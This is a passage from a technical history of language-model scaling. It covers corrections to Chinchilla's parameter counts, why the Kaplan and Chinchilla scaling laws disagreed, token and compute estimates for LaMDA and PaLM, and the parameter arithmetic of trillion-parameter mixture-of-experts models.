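In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the standard formula for counting parameters gave the wrong total for all 50 test models listed in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, by up to 15.2 percent. Counting five attention matrices per layer instead of four gave the right total for 44 of them. The fifth is presumably the relative-position matrix that also accounts for Gopher's missing 22 billion parameters. The best ratio of training tokens to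 parameters stayed close to 20 whichever count they used.

The optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters probably depends on the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek that found fewer tokens per parameter were optimal with better text, so twenty is best treated as a rough figure.

### Why the two scaling laws disagreed

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then changed one thing at a time until they got DeepMind's result. They used over 900 training runs on two collections of web text, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table shows the exponent for the best number of parameters after each change.

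| Change | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020 set-up) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the arithmetic in the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and learning rate for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting point is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88 and adjusted it for batch size.

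The largest change came from counting the arithmetic in the last layer, which the 2020 study left out. That arithmetic hardly matters in a model like GPT-3, but it made up roughly 90 percent of the total in the smallest test models.

The warm-up in the 2020 runs lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. For many small models, this was longer than the most efficient length for the whole training run. They had to train past that length to finish the warm-up, so the best number of tokens looked too high at small budgets. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

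The batch size caused a similar problem. With about half a million tokens per step, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps, which was probably too few. Once the researchers had tuned the settings for each model size, the model size they calculated for Chinchilla's compute budget was within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size.

DeepMind's learning-rate explanation accounts for only about 0.03 of the difference. The best runs in the reproduction used at most 10 billion tokens, and the long schedule lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent over that many tokens, so the rate was almost constant in all of them. The runs that finally matched DeepMind's law also used a constant rate. Lowering the rate still improves a model, but it has little effect on the best balance between parameters and tokens.

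*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. It starts from DeepMind's formula, leaves the vocabulary table out of the parameter count and the compute, and simulates models of the sizes used in 2020. The resulting exponent is 0.74 with DeepMind's constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, close to the 0.73 in the 2020 law.

For example, by that paper's conversion formula, a model with 100,000 parameters in its layers has about 2.3 million in total, and one with 10 million in its layers has about 20 million. The total grows about ninefold, so under DeepMind's law the training data should also grow about ninefold. Someone who counts only the parameters in the layers sees the model grow 100-fold while the data grow ninefold, and concludes that size matters much more than data. In large models, the table's share of the parameters is negligible,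 so the problem disappears.

The two 2024 studies disagree about how much the other factors matter. The calculation leaves out the long warm-up, and its target is the adjusted exponent of 0.73 instead of the original 0.88. Porian and colleagues give the fuller explanation, because they tested each change in models about the same size as those in the 2020 study.

### Training past 20 tokens per parameter

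Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives roughly the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. This ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to use the model afterwards, which is about two FLOP per parameter for every token processed or generated. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so it needs a quarter of the compute to run. A developer who expects heavy use can train an even smaller model on even more tokens.

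Under the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's, would need about 3.65 trillion tokens to reach the same loss, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, 30 percent more than Chinchilla, but running it would take half as much computation per token. The smaller model would need less computation overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for users.

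By the same formula, though, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla's loss, however long it trained on the same kind of text.

Newer ways of using models strengthen the case for small ones because they use more tokens per question. A model may write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or a developer may have it attempt a problem many times and choose the best answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) finds that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters rises above 20 at large budgets when the compute for reasoning counts too. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) makes a similar case for repeated attempts.

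The main training phase of Reflection AI's Beam model, from 2026, used about 1,020 tokens per active parameter, or 47 if all of its parameters count. The active count matters more for running costs, but neither ratio is directly comparable with Chinchilla's 20, because DeepMind derived its rule from dense models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that tokens per active parameter grew by a factor of 3.1 a year from 2022 to 2025 among models whose parameters anyone can download.

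Writers sometimes confuse tokens per parameter with multiples of the recommended ratio. Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, had about 290 tokens per parameter, or 14 times the recommended ratio. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* describes it as having about 290 times the recommended ratio.

Czech and colleagues note that developers still often train the largest model in a family on close to the amount of data that makes best use of training compute, and the small and medium ones on far more. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, a dense model from 2024, was trained on 26 tokens per parameter, according to Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*. Qwen2-72B, a smaller dense model that the Chinese company Alibaba released the same month, was trained on 96.

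The smallest model in that family, Qwen2-0.5B, was trained on far more data for its size. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) gives its training data as 12 trillion tokens, which is 24,000 tokens per parameter and about 1,200 times the recommended amount. The paper also points out that the supply of useful text limits how far developers can take this approach. Even at 1,000 tokens per parameter, a dense model of GPT-3's size would need 175 trillion tokens, about 74 times as many as MassiveText holds.

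## LaMDA and PaLM: Google's large dense models

Google published two large dense models in early 2022. LaMDA, from January, has 137 billion parameters and trained for 57.7 days on 1,024 TPU v3 chips. Published counts of its training tokens range from 168 billion to 1.5 trillion, while Google's hardware figures suggest about 430 billion. PaLM, from April, has 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens with 6,144 TPU v4 chips. Its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times as much as GPT-3's and more than any other run of the period with published figures.

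### LaMDA's wide layers

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a conversation model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192. The usual formula for parameter count, 12 × layers × width², gives 51.5 billion, little more than a third of the published 137 billion.

The missing parameters are inside the layers, which are much larger than GPT-3's for their width. LaMDA's attention block works with lists of 16,384 numbers, twice the width, so its four matrices hold 8 × width² parameters instead of 4 × width². The feed-forward block expands each list to eight times its length, where a standard one expands it to four times. It also has a third matrix, which produces a second expanded list that controls how much of the first one passes through. Three matrices of 8 × width² make 24, and the attention block brings the multiplier to 32:

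32 × 64 × 8,192² = 137.4 billion

The same multiplier gives 2.1 billion and 8.6 billion parameters for two smaller LaMDA models, which Google lists as 2 billion and 8 billion. The published count excludes the token table, which would add only 0.3 billion parameters to the largest model.

### What Google collected

Google collected 1.56 trillion words, or 2.81 trillion tokens, to train LaMDA. Half of the data was dialogue from public forums. C4, programming websites and English Wikipedia each supplied an eighth, and the rest came from other web pages, half of them in English.

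An eighth of LaMDA's 2.81-trillion-token dataset would be 351 billion tokens, but DeepMind's copy of Wikipedia had only 4 billion, so Wikipedia's one-eighth share can't be a share of distinct text. Either the shares describe how often Google sampled each source, or the 2.81 trillion tokens already include repeated text. If LaMDA trained on about 430 billion tokens and an eighth of them came from Wikipedia, it went through Wikipedia roughly 13 times, compared with 3.4 times for GPT-3.

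### How many tokens LaMDA trained on

Thoppilan and colleagues calculate the training compute from the hardware:

1,024 chips × 4.99 × 10⁶ s × 123 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 56.5% = 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP

The paper confusingly describes the chips as having "achieved 123 TFLOPS/sec with 56.5% FLOPS utilization". The TPU v3's peak rate is 123 teraFLOP/s, and each chip achieved 56.5 percent of that, or 69.5 teraFLOP/s.

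By the 6ND rule, training a model with 137 billion parameters takes 8.22 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP is enough for 432 billion tokens. This estimate assumes that the 56.5 percent is model utilisation, which excludes recomputed work. If it included recomputed work, the chips would have processed as few as 324 billion tokens.

*GSPMD* (2021), which describes the Google software that split LaMDA across its chips, includes a benchmark that helps to settle this. The benchmark model has the same number of layers as LaMDA, the same width and the same 137.4 billion parameters in its layers, though more of them are in the attention blocks. It ran on 2,048 TPU v3 cores (1,024 chips) and processed 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens in 6.31 seconds. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is 54 percent of the chips' peak rate, and adding the computation for comparing tokens in the attention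 blocks raises it to about 56 percent. The published utilisation is 56.5 percent, so it does not include recomputation.

The LaMDA paper gives exactly that utilisation, so Thoppilan and colleagues may have taken it from the benchmark instead of measuring it during the run. The benchmark used batches twice the size of LaMDA's, and larger batches generally raise utilisation, so the estimate of 432 billion tokens is more likely to be too high than too low. At the benchmark's speed of about 83,000 tokens per second, LaMDA would have processed about 414 billion tokens in 57.7 days.

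Other published counts differ greatly from this one. Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion training tokens for LaMDA in their comparison of large models, and Wei and colleagues list 674 billion. CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) gives 1.5 trillion, citing internal Google documents. An appendix to the LaMDA paper gives 3 million training steps of 256,000 tokens each, or 768 billion tokens. The last column below shows the share of their peak rate at which 1,024 chips would have had to run to train on each number of tokens in 57.7 days.

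| Tokens | Where the count comes from | Share of peak required |
|---|---|---|
| 168 billion | Hoffmann and colleagues | 22% |
| 432 billion | Calculated from the LaMDA paper's compute | 56.5% |
| 674 billion | Wei and colleagues | 88% |
| 768 billion | Steps × batch size in the LaMDA paper | 101% |
| 1.5 trillion | Google documents seen by CNBC | 196% |
| 2.81 trillion | Size of the corpus | 368% |

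The chips could not have processed even 768 billion tokens in that time. CNBC's figure of 1.5 trillion tokens is probably the corpus size of 1.56 trillion words, mislabeled as tokens.

Wei and colleagues' 674 billion is probably also a step count multiplied by a batch size. At 256,000 tokens per step, it would be 2.6 million steps, which the LaMDA paper could have rounded to 3 million. For the two smaller models, the step counts in the LaMDA paper give 128 and 133 billion tokens, and Wei and colleagues list 137 and 132 billion, so both sets of figures seem to come from similar records. But training on 674 billion tokens in the reported time would have required 88 percent of the chips' peak speed, far above anything developers measured in this period. At 56.5 percent, the run would have taken 90 days.

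Something in the LaMDA paper's appendix must therefore be wrong. Its entry for the 2-billion-parameter model has the same problem, because 501,000 steps in 1.5 days on 64 chips would have required about one and a half times the chips' peak rate. For the largest model, the step count could still be right if Google used smaller batches for much of the run, as OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepMind did early in their own runs. An average of about 165,000 tokens per step would give 432 billion tokens in 2.6 million steps, but the appendix gives 256,000 tokens per step for all the models.

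The figure of 168 billion tokens is harder to explain. At 56.5 percent utilisation, the hardware would have needed only 22 days to process that many. Hoffmann and colleagues cite the LaMDA paper, but its steps, batches and chip time all imply much larger counts. They may have had a count from an earlier or shorter training run, but this is a guess.

LaMDA's ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which token count is used. With 168 billion tokens, the ratio is 1.2, and LaMDA looks even less thoroughly trained than GPT-3. With 432 billion, it is 3.2, nearly twice GPT-3's and the highest of the large dense models covered so far, apart from Chinchilla. The larger count also fits LaMDA's total training compute, which is 13 percent more than GPT-3's even though LaMDA has about a fifth fewer parameters.

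These figures cover only the main training run. Google then trained LaMDA further on conversations that people had written and rated. This extra training took 36 hours on 64 chips, less than 0.2 percent of the chip time of the main run.

### PaLM's data and compute

PaLM is nearly four times the size of LaMDA, though Google's mixture-of-experts model GLaM had more parameters in total.

The announcement by Narang and Chowdhery gives PaLM's size and number of chips but not its training tokens. Wei and colleagues list 780 billion, as does CNBC. Wei and colleagues are a good source for this number, because Narang and Chowdhery thank both Jason Wei and Yi Tay as members of the PaLM team. By the 6ND rule, the compute was:

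6 × 540 billion × 780 billion = 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training PaLM took eight times as much computation as training GPT-3, five times as much as Gopher and nearly three times as much as Megatron-Turing NLG. The 1,024 chips that trained LaMDA would have needed more than a year to train PaLM at the same speed.

PaLM's training text included web pages, books, Wikipedia, conversations and code from GitHub. About 22 percent of it was in languages other than English and 5 percent was code. If those shares apply to the training tokens, PaLM processed about 170 billion tokens of non-English text and 39 billion of code, compared with 9 billion of code for Gopher.

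PaLM's tokens aren't quite comparable with those of other models. Its vocabulary splits every number into digits and keeps all spaces, which matters for code. Both choices tend to produce more tokens from the same text, whereas Jurassic-1's vocabulary of whole phrases tends to produce fewer. For ordinary English prose, the increase should be small.

### How two pods shared the work

A TPU v4 pod has 4,096 chips, four times as many as a TPU v3 pod. Google trained PaLM on 6,144 chips in two v4 pods, three quarters of the pods' combined 8,192. If Google divided the chips equally, it used 3,072 in each pod.

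*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) explains why Google's developers often leave part of a pod unused. Each host computer controls four chips, so a full pod has 1,024 hosts, and training across the full pod stops if any of them fails. If each host works 99.9 percent of the time and failures are independent, all 1,024 work at once only about 36 percent of the time. A job on 3,072 chips needs 768 hosts and leaves a quarter of the pod as spares. Switches with tiny moving mirrors redirect the light in the pod's optical cables, so the system can replace a broken group of chips with a spare one.

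Google used data parallelism between the two pods, so each held a complete copy of PaLM. At 20 bytes per parameter, a copy needs about 10.8 terabytes, a ninth of the memory in a pod's 3,072 chips. Within each pod, Google split the model's matrices across chips and divided the pod's share of the batch among groups of chips.

At the end of each step, the pods had to combine their corrections. *Pathways* (2022), which describes the software that coordinated the training, reports a smaller test of this method using a 136-billion-parameter model on two groups of 1,024 TPU cores. The chips added up the corrections within each group over the fast links. The groups then exchanged 1,030 gigabytes of results over the data centre's ordinary network. Training ran at about 97 percent of the speed of a single group with twice as many cores. At the same rate per parameter, PaLM's pods would have exchanged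 about 4 terabytes at every step.

Gopher's four pods worked as a pipeline, which sends less data between pods, but Gopher lost around 9 percent of its chips' capacity this way. PaLM's two pods could start each batch at the same time, but they had to exchange much more data at the end.

### What the 57.8 percent includes

Narang and Chowdhery report that PaLM's training reached 57.8 percent "hardware FLOPs utilization", which they call the highest for a language model of this scale. They attribute this to the way Google divided the work and to a change in the model's layers. In a standard layer, the feed-forward block takes the attention block's output as its input, so it has to run second. PaLM's layers give both blocks the same input, so the chips can compute both at the same time.

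Hardware utilisation includes recomputed work, so it can be a misleading measure of training speed. *GSPMD* gives an example in which Google's researchers trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 256 TPU cores, once with its matrices split across the cores and once with a pipeline as well. The pipeline raised measured utilisation from 41.3 to 51.8 percent, but processing the same number of sequences took 24 percent longer. The measurement counted recomputed work as useful, along with calculations that parts of the pipeline ran on filler data when they had no real data to process.

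PaLM had no pipeline between its pods, so its model utilisation depends mainly on how much the chips recomputed. If they recalculated the whole forward pass, a quarter of their arithmetic was repeated work, and model utilisation was about 43 percent. With no recomputation, model utilisation would have been 57.8 percent. Even the lower figure is well above the 30 percent for Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG.

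### At least 30 days

Together with the chip count and the TPU v4's peak rate, the utilisation gives the shortest time the run could have taken:

2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (6,144 × 275 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 57.8%) = 2.59 × 10⁶ s, or 30 days

This is a minimum because it counts all of the chips' arithmetic as required work. With full recomputation, the run would have taken 40 days. Both figures are based on all 6,144 chips working without interruption.

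Jouppi and colleagues write that PaLM sustained 57.8 percent of peak "over 50 days". Taken literally, that would be 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two-thirds more than the 6ND total. Recomputation can account for at most half of the difference. The 57.8 percent is therefore probably the speed during normal running, and the 50 days probably include interruptions. Jouppi and colleagues mention that training at this scale has to go back to a saved copy of the model after a failure, which means repeating some steps. Google may also have used fewer chips for part of the run.

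Multiplying the chips' peak speed by the 50 days and the 57.8 percent gives a figure for training compute that is much too large. The 50 days can still be used to check the number of tokens. The 6ND total is 35 percent of what the chips could have done at peak speed in that time, which is normal for the period and plausible for a run with some interruptions. A token count several times larger than 780 billion would not be consistent with the 50 days.

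Each chip could also do much more by 2022. PaLM trained on 6,144 chips for fifty days, or 307,000 chip-days. That is about twice GPT-3's 148,000 chip-days, for eight times the compute.

### Too late for Chinchilla

PaLM trained on 1.4 tokens per parameter, slightly fewer than GPT-3's 1.7. Google announced it on 4 April 2022, less than a week after DeepMind's Chinchilla paper recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. To finish by then, a 30-day training run must have started by early March and a 50-day run by mid-February, so Google had settled PaLM's size before the Chinchilla paper was published.

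At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of PaLM's size would need 10.8 trillion tokens, 14 times as many as Google used. For the compute Google used, the recommended size is about 145 billion parameters, slightly larger than LaMDA, with 2.9 trillion tokens.

PaLM was still better than Chinchilla on most tests, because Google used more than four times the compute. Narang and Chowdhery report that it beat earlier large models, including Chinchilla, on 28 of 29 English-language tasks. The corrected version of DeepMind's formula also predicts a lower loss for PaLM, with limited size and data adding 0.132, compared with 0.156 for Chinchilla. The figure would have been 0.120 for the 145-billion-parameter model that Google could have trained instead.

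Google announced PaLM 2 in May 2023 without publishing its size or training data. A week later, CNBC reported, citing internal documents, that the model had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. That is 10.6 tokens per parameter, more than seven times PaLM's ratio but only about half of what DeepMind had recommended. By the 6ND rule, a training run of that size takes 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times PaLM's total.

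PaLM 2's count of 3.6 trillion tokens is uncertain because it comes from leaked documents that CNBC saw, and Google declined to comment on it. The same documents gave LaMDA 1.5 trillion tokens, more than its chips could have processed, so the 3.6 trillion could also be the size of a corpus rather than the number of tokens processed in training. Google did confirm that PaLM 2 was smaller than PaLM and that it had used "compute-optimal scaling", a phrase that echoes the title of DeepMind's Chinchilla paper.

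## Models with a trillion parameters or more

In 2021 and 2022 several developers announced models with more than a trillion parameters. All were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Google's Switch Transformer and GLaM are the best documented, and neither took much more compute than GPT-3. The two largest models announced, with 10 trillion and 174 trillion parameters, came from China. They were built to show that a system could run a model of that size and were not finished models.

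| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-C | Google | 1.57 trillion | 1.5 billion | at least 0.5 trillion | 1,024 TPU v3, 27 days |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of AI | 1.75 trillion | 5 to 8 billion (estimate) | unknown | unknown |
| M6-10T | Alibaba | 10 trillion | unknown | 20 to 30 billion (estimate) | 512 V100, 10 days |
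| GLaM | Google | 1.16 trillion | 96.6 billion | 600 billion | 1,024 TPU v4, about 51 days |
| BaGuaLu | Tsinghua University and partners | up to 174 trillion | unknown | unknown | Sunway supercomputer, time unknown |

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In a standard layer, every token goes through the same feed-forward block, which holds two-thirds of the layer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward blocks of the same shape, called experts, each with its own parameters. A small matrix, the router, determines which experts process each token.

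Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, describe the steps. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers by its matrix, which gives one score, h, for each of the N experts. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(h_i) ÷ (e^(h_1) + … + e^(h_N))

The token goes to the expert with the highest probability, or to the top two in some designs. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its probability and adds up the results. Because the probabilities affect the output, training can adjust the router along with the rest of the model.

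Earlier researchers thought that a router had to compare at least two experts per token to learn. Fedus and colleagues tested this with models that had 128 experts. Models that sent each token to one expert took 63 to 73 hours to reach a set quality, compared with 69 to 81 hours for those that sent each token to two.

Adding experts makes a model larger but barely changes the work per token. In the largest Switch Transformer, each expert has 25.6 million parameters, and the router has only 2,080 parameters per expert. Doubling the 2,048 experts in a layer would add 52 billion parameters, but each token would use only 4 million more. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in a family of small test models. Increasing the number of experts from 64 to 256 raised the total from 27 to 105 billion parameters, but the number used per token rose only from 1.879 to 1.886 billion.

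The experts sit on different chips, so each token has to travel to the chip that holds its expert and back again. Google's chips also need to know in advance how many tokens each expert will process:

expert capacity = tokens in the batch ÷ number of experts × capacity factor

With about a million tokens, 2,048 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has 640 places. A token whose expert is full passes to the next layer unchanged. In Fedus and colleagues' experiments, this typically happened to less than 1 percent of tokens. Empty places still use computation because the chips process them as filler.

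To keep the router from overloading a few experts, developers add a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = α × N × (f_1 × P_1 + … + f_N × P_N)

Here f_i is the share of tokens that the router sends to expert i, P_i is the average probability it gives that expert, and α is a constant, 0.01 in the Switch Transformer. If the tokens are spread evenly, the penalty is 0.01. If the router sent every token to one expert with full certainty, the penalty would be N times as large.

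The 6ND rule counts only active parameters here, so a very large model can take little compute to train. For example, GShard-600B, a translation model that Google trained in April 2020, has 619 billion parameters, of which 0.25 percent are active, according to Patterson and colleagues. It trained for 3.1 days on 1,024 TPU v3 chips and took 1.33 × 10²² FLOP, about 4 percent of GPT-3's total, though it has 3.5 times as many parameters as GPT-3.

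### Switch Transformer

Google published the Switch Transformer in January 2021. Reported sizes for its largest version, Switch-C, include 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 trillion parameters. Patterson and colleagues use 1.5 trillion, while Fedus and colleagues give 1.6 trillion in the text and 1.571 trillion in a table.

The dimensions settle the question. Like T5, Switch-C has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, with 15 layers each. Every layer has 2,048 experts, and each expert has two matrices of 2,080 by 6,144 numbers:

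30 × 2,048 × 2 × 2,080 × 6,144 = 1,570.3 billion

The attention blocks, routers and token table add about 1 billion, for a total of 1,571 billion, which rounds to 1.6 trillion, not 1.7 trillion. Counting one expert per layer plus the attention blocks gives 1.5 billion active parameters, or 0.1 percent of the total.

The number of experts also supports the chip count. Fedus and colleagues placed one expert from each layer on each processor core. A TPU v3 chip has two cores, so 2,048 experts per layer require 1,024 chips, the number Patterson and colleagues list.

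The compute is harder to confirm. Patterson and colleagues date the run to October 2020 and put it at 27 days, with each chip performing 34.4 teraFLOP/s:

1,024 × 2.33 × 10⁶ s × 34.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 8.2 × 10²² FLOP

This is about a quarter of GPT-3's total. The run used 179 megawatt-hours, or 14 percent of the energy for GPT-3.

Fedus and colleagues' figures imply that training Switch-C took only about a fifteenth of the measured total. They give 890 billion FLOP for the forward pass of one sequence, and training on it takes three times that. With T5's standard 512 tokens per sequence, a batch of about a million tokens holds 2,048 sequences, so a million steps, the length of T5's training, would take 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The method seems sound, because the same calculation for T5 gives 3.9 × 10²² FLOP, close to the 4.05 × 10²² that Patterson and colleagues measured.

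Filler probably accounts for some of this. Each core handles 512 tokens per step but must reserve at least one place for each of the 2,048 experts, so at least three-quarters of the places are empty. That would make the experts' arithmetic at least four times as large, but the total arithmetic only about 2.5 times as large.

The chip time doesn't fit either. The run took 2.7 times as many chip-days as T5's, yet Fedus and colleagues report that Switch-C reached a given quality four times as fast as T5. Google may have trained the model for much longer than the paper describes, or Patterson and colleagues may have measured a different version. The 8.2 × 10²² FLOP that Patterson and colleagues give is best read as the computation the chips did in that run, and a table that lists it next to 6ND totals would need a note.

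### GLaM

GLaM, from December 2021, has far more active parameters. In half of its 64 layers, a router picks two of 64 experts for each token, and the other layers are dense. The width is 8,192, the same as LaMDA's, and each expert has two matrices of 8,192 by 32,768. The parameters add up like this:

| Part of the model | Total parameters | Active for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in 32 layers | 1,099.5 billion | 34.4 billion |
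| Attention blocks in 64 layers | 34.4 billion | 34.4 billion |
| Feed-forward blocks in 32 dense layers | 25.8 billion | 25.8 billion |
| Token table | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Sum | 1,161.7 billion | 96.6 billion |

The count of active parameters matches the published one exactly. The published total of 1.2 trillion is rounded from 1.16 trillion. About 8 percent of the parameters are active.

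Google collected 1.6 trillion tokens and trained GLaM on 600 billion. In an appendix to their paper, Du and colleagues write that the model "was trained on over 1.6 trillion tokens", but that figure is the size of the whole dataset. Wikipedia supplied 6 percent of the training text from only 3 billion tokens, so the model went through it about 12 times. They write that they chose each source's share partly to avoid over-sampling small sources such as Wikipedia.

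By the 6ND rule, the compute was:

6 × 96.6 billion × 600 billion = 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP

That is 11 percent more than GPT-3's. Using the total parameters would give 4.2 × 10²⁴, more than PaLM's.

Du and colleagues give the training time only up to 280 billion tokens, which took 574 hours on 1,024 TPU v4 chips. This implies 28 percent model utilisation, which is plausible. At the same speed, 600 billion tokens would take about 1,230 hours, or 51 days.

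The paper's best-known claim is that training GLaM took about a third of the energy used to train GPT-3, 456 megawatt-hours compared with 1,287. The saving came from newer chips and better software, which did about three times as much useful arithmetic per megawatt-hour. The mixture-of-experts design does not explain it, because GLaM's full run needed slightly more arithmetic than GPT-3's.

GLaM's design made a difference at 280 billion training tokens. At that point the model had used 213 megawatt-hours of energy, a sixth of what GPT-3 used, and about half of GPT-3's compute, but it already matched or beat GPT-3 in all six of Du and colleagues' comparisons.

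The finished model's average scores on 29 language tasks were also higher:

| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | GLaM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 62.7 |
| One | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| A few | 65.2 | 68.1 |

Some of this lead may come from the training data. Du and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, with and without filtering the web pages for quality, and the model trained on filtered pages did consistently better. They also compared mixture-of-experts models with dense models trained on GLaM's data, which is a fairer test of the design. The mixture-of-experts models generally did better for the same computation per token, though on language-understanding tasks only the larger ones had an advantage.

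### The largest announcements from China

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0 on 1 June 2021. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) reported that its 1.75 trillion parameters were a record, ahead of the Switch Transformer's 1.6 trillion. The model handles both images and text and was trained on 4.9 terabytes of data, including 1.2 terabytes each of Chinese and English text.

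The researchers built Wu Dao by extending a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters with 480 experts, according to *GLM-130B* (2022), a post by Tsinghua KEG, a research group that worked on Wu Dao. For the total to reach 1.75 trillion, each set of experts must hold about 3.6 billion parameters, roughly three-quarters as many as the original model. A token would then use about 5 billion parameters with one expert per layer, or 8 billion with two.

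Wu Dao 2.0 was trained, and its developers showed it writing poems and captioning images. Its training is poorly documented. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* reports that the academy's FastMoE software allowed training on both supercomputers and ordinary GPUs, but this doesn't establish how many chips the run used. The article also describes the model as "trained on 1.75 trillion parameters", which wrongly treats parameters as training data.

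Alibaba's M6-10T followed in October 2021. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021) report in *M6-10T* that the model has 48 layers with 10,240 experts each, a width of 1,024 and an inner width of 9,984. The experts therefore have 10.05 trillion parameters (48 × 10,240 × 2 × 1,024 × 9,984).

Ten trillion parameters don't fit in the memory of the 512 V100s that Alibaba used. Even as 16-bit numbers, they take up 20 terabytes, and 512 of the larger-memory V100s hold 16. Alibaba kept some of the parameters in the main memory of the host computers and copied them to the GPUs as needed. The copying was slow, and each training step took about 180 seconds.

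To save time, Lin and colleagues first trained a version in which all 48 layers shared one set of parameters. This version had about 209 billion distinct parameters, fitted on 256 GPUs and took 14 seconds per step. They then gave each layer its own copy of the shared parameters, so that the copies could diverge, and continued training on 512 GPUs.

The run lasted about 10 days and 15,000 steps. Given the two step times, about 11,000 steps must have used the shared version and about 4,000 the full model. If the run used eight sequences per GPU and 512 tokens per sequence, as in Alibaba's smaller tests, it processed 20 to 30 billion tokens, less than a tenth as many as GPT-3. It took at most 5,120 chip-days, compared with GPT-3's 148,000 on the same type of chip.

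Lin and colleagues report that M6-10T predicted Alibaba's corpus better than the company's earlier trillion-parameter model did after the same number of training samples. They left open whether it would do better at actual tasks. Lin and colleagues did train M6-10T, but it is better described as a demonstration of a training method.

BaGuaLu is a training system for China's new Sunway supercomputer. In 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that the machine had run a model "as sophisticated as a human brain", because the model's 174 trillion parameters rivalled the number of synapses in the brain. In *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models*, Ma, Zhai and colleagues also write that they trained a model of this size.

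In their conference paper, the developers more cautiously described 174 trillion parameters as a size that the system could train. They measured its speed on a model with 14.5 trillion. No token count, training time or language-test score is known for the larger model, so 174 trillion measures what the supercomputer could hold and run.

### Total or active parameters

The total parameter count of the largest models grew a thousandfold in two years, from GPT-3's 175 billion to BaGuaLu's 174 trillion. Critics object that ranking models by total parameters compares different kinds of models, and the experiments mostly support them. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) compares a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters to a dense model with 6.7 billion that used the same compute. The larger model was better, but its fair comparison was a dense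 model less than a hundredth of its size. Tsinghua KEG also concluded that mixture-of-experts models do worse than dense models with the same number of parameters, and chose a dense design for its next large model.

Switch-C and Switch-XXL are two versions of the Switch Transformer from the same paper. Switch-XXL has 395 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Switch-C, but does about seven times as much computation per sequence. (Fedus and colleagues list 64 experts per layer for Switch-XXL, but its dimensions give 395 billion parameters only with 128 experts.) Switch-XXL predicted text better after the same number of training steps, and scored 89.6 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, compared with 87.7 for Switch-C.

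Total parameters still matter for memory. Each token uses only 8 percent of GLaM's parameters, but the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. At 2 bytes per parameter, GLaM needs at least 73 TPU v4 chips to hold it, while GPT-3 would fit on 11. Du and colleagues note that this makes such models expensive to run when few people are using them. With heavy use, many requests can share the chips, and the lower computation per token matters more.

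Total parameters also seem to affect how much factual knowledge a model stores. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, GLaM scored 75.0 with one worked example, while GPT-3 scored 71.2 with 64, although GPT-3 uses nearly twice as many parameters per token. After training on about half as much text as T5, Switch-XXL scored higher than T5 on TriviaQA (47.5 to 42.9) but lower on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks (87.5 to 89.3).

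However, the benefit of adding experts shrinks quickly. Fedus and colleagues trained versions of a small model that differed only in the number of experts. The expert counts below are calculated from the published sizes, and a lower loss is better.

| Experts per expert layer | Total parameters | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 0.2 billion | 1.636 | |
| 16 | 1.1 billion | 1.505 | 0.131 |
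| 32 | 2.0 billion | 1.474 | 0.031 |
| 64 | 3.8 billion | 1.444 | 0.030 |
| 128 | 7.4 billion | 1.432 | 0.012 |
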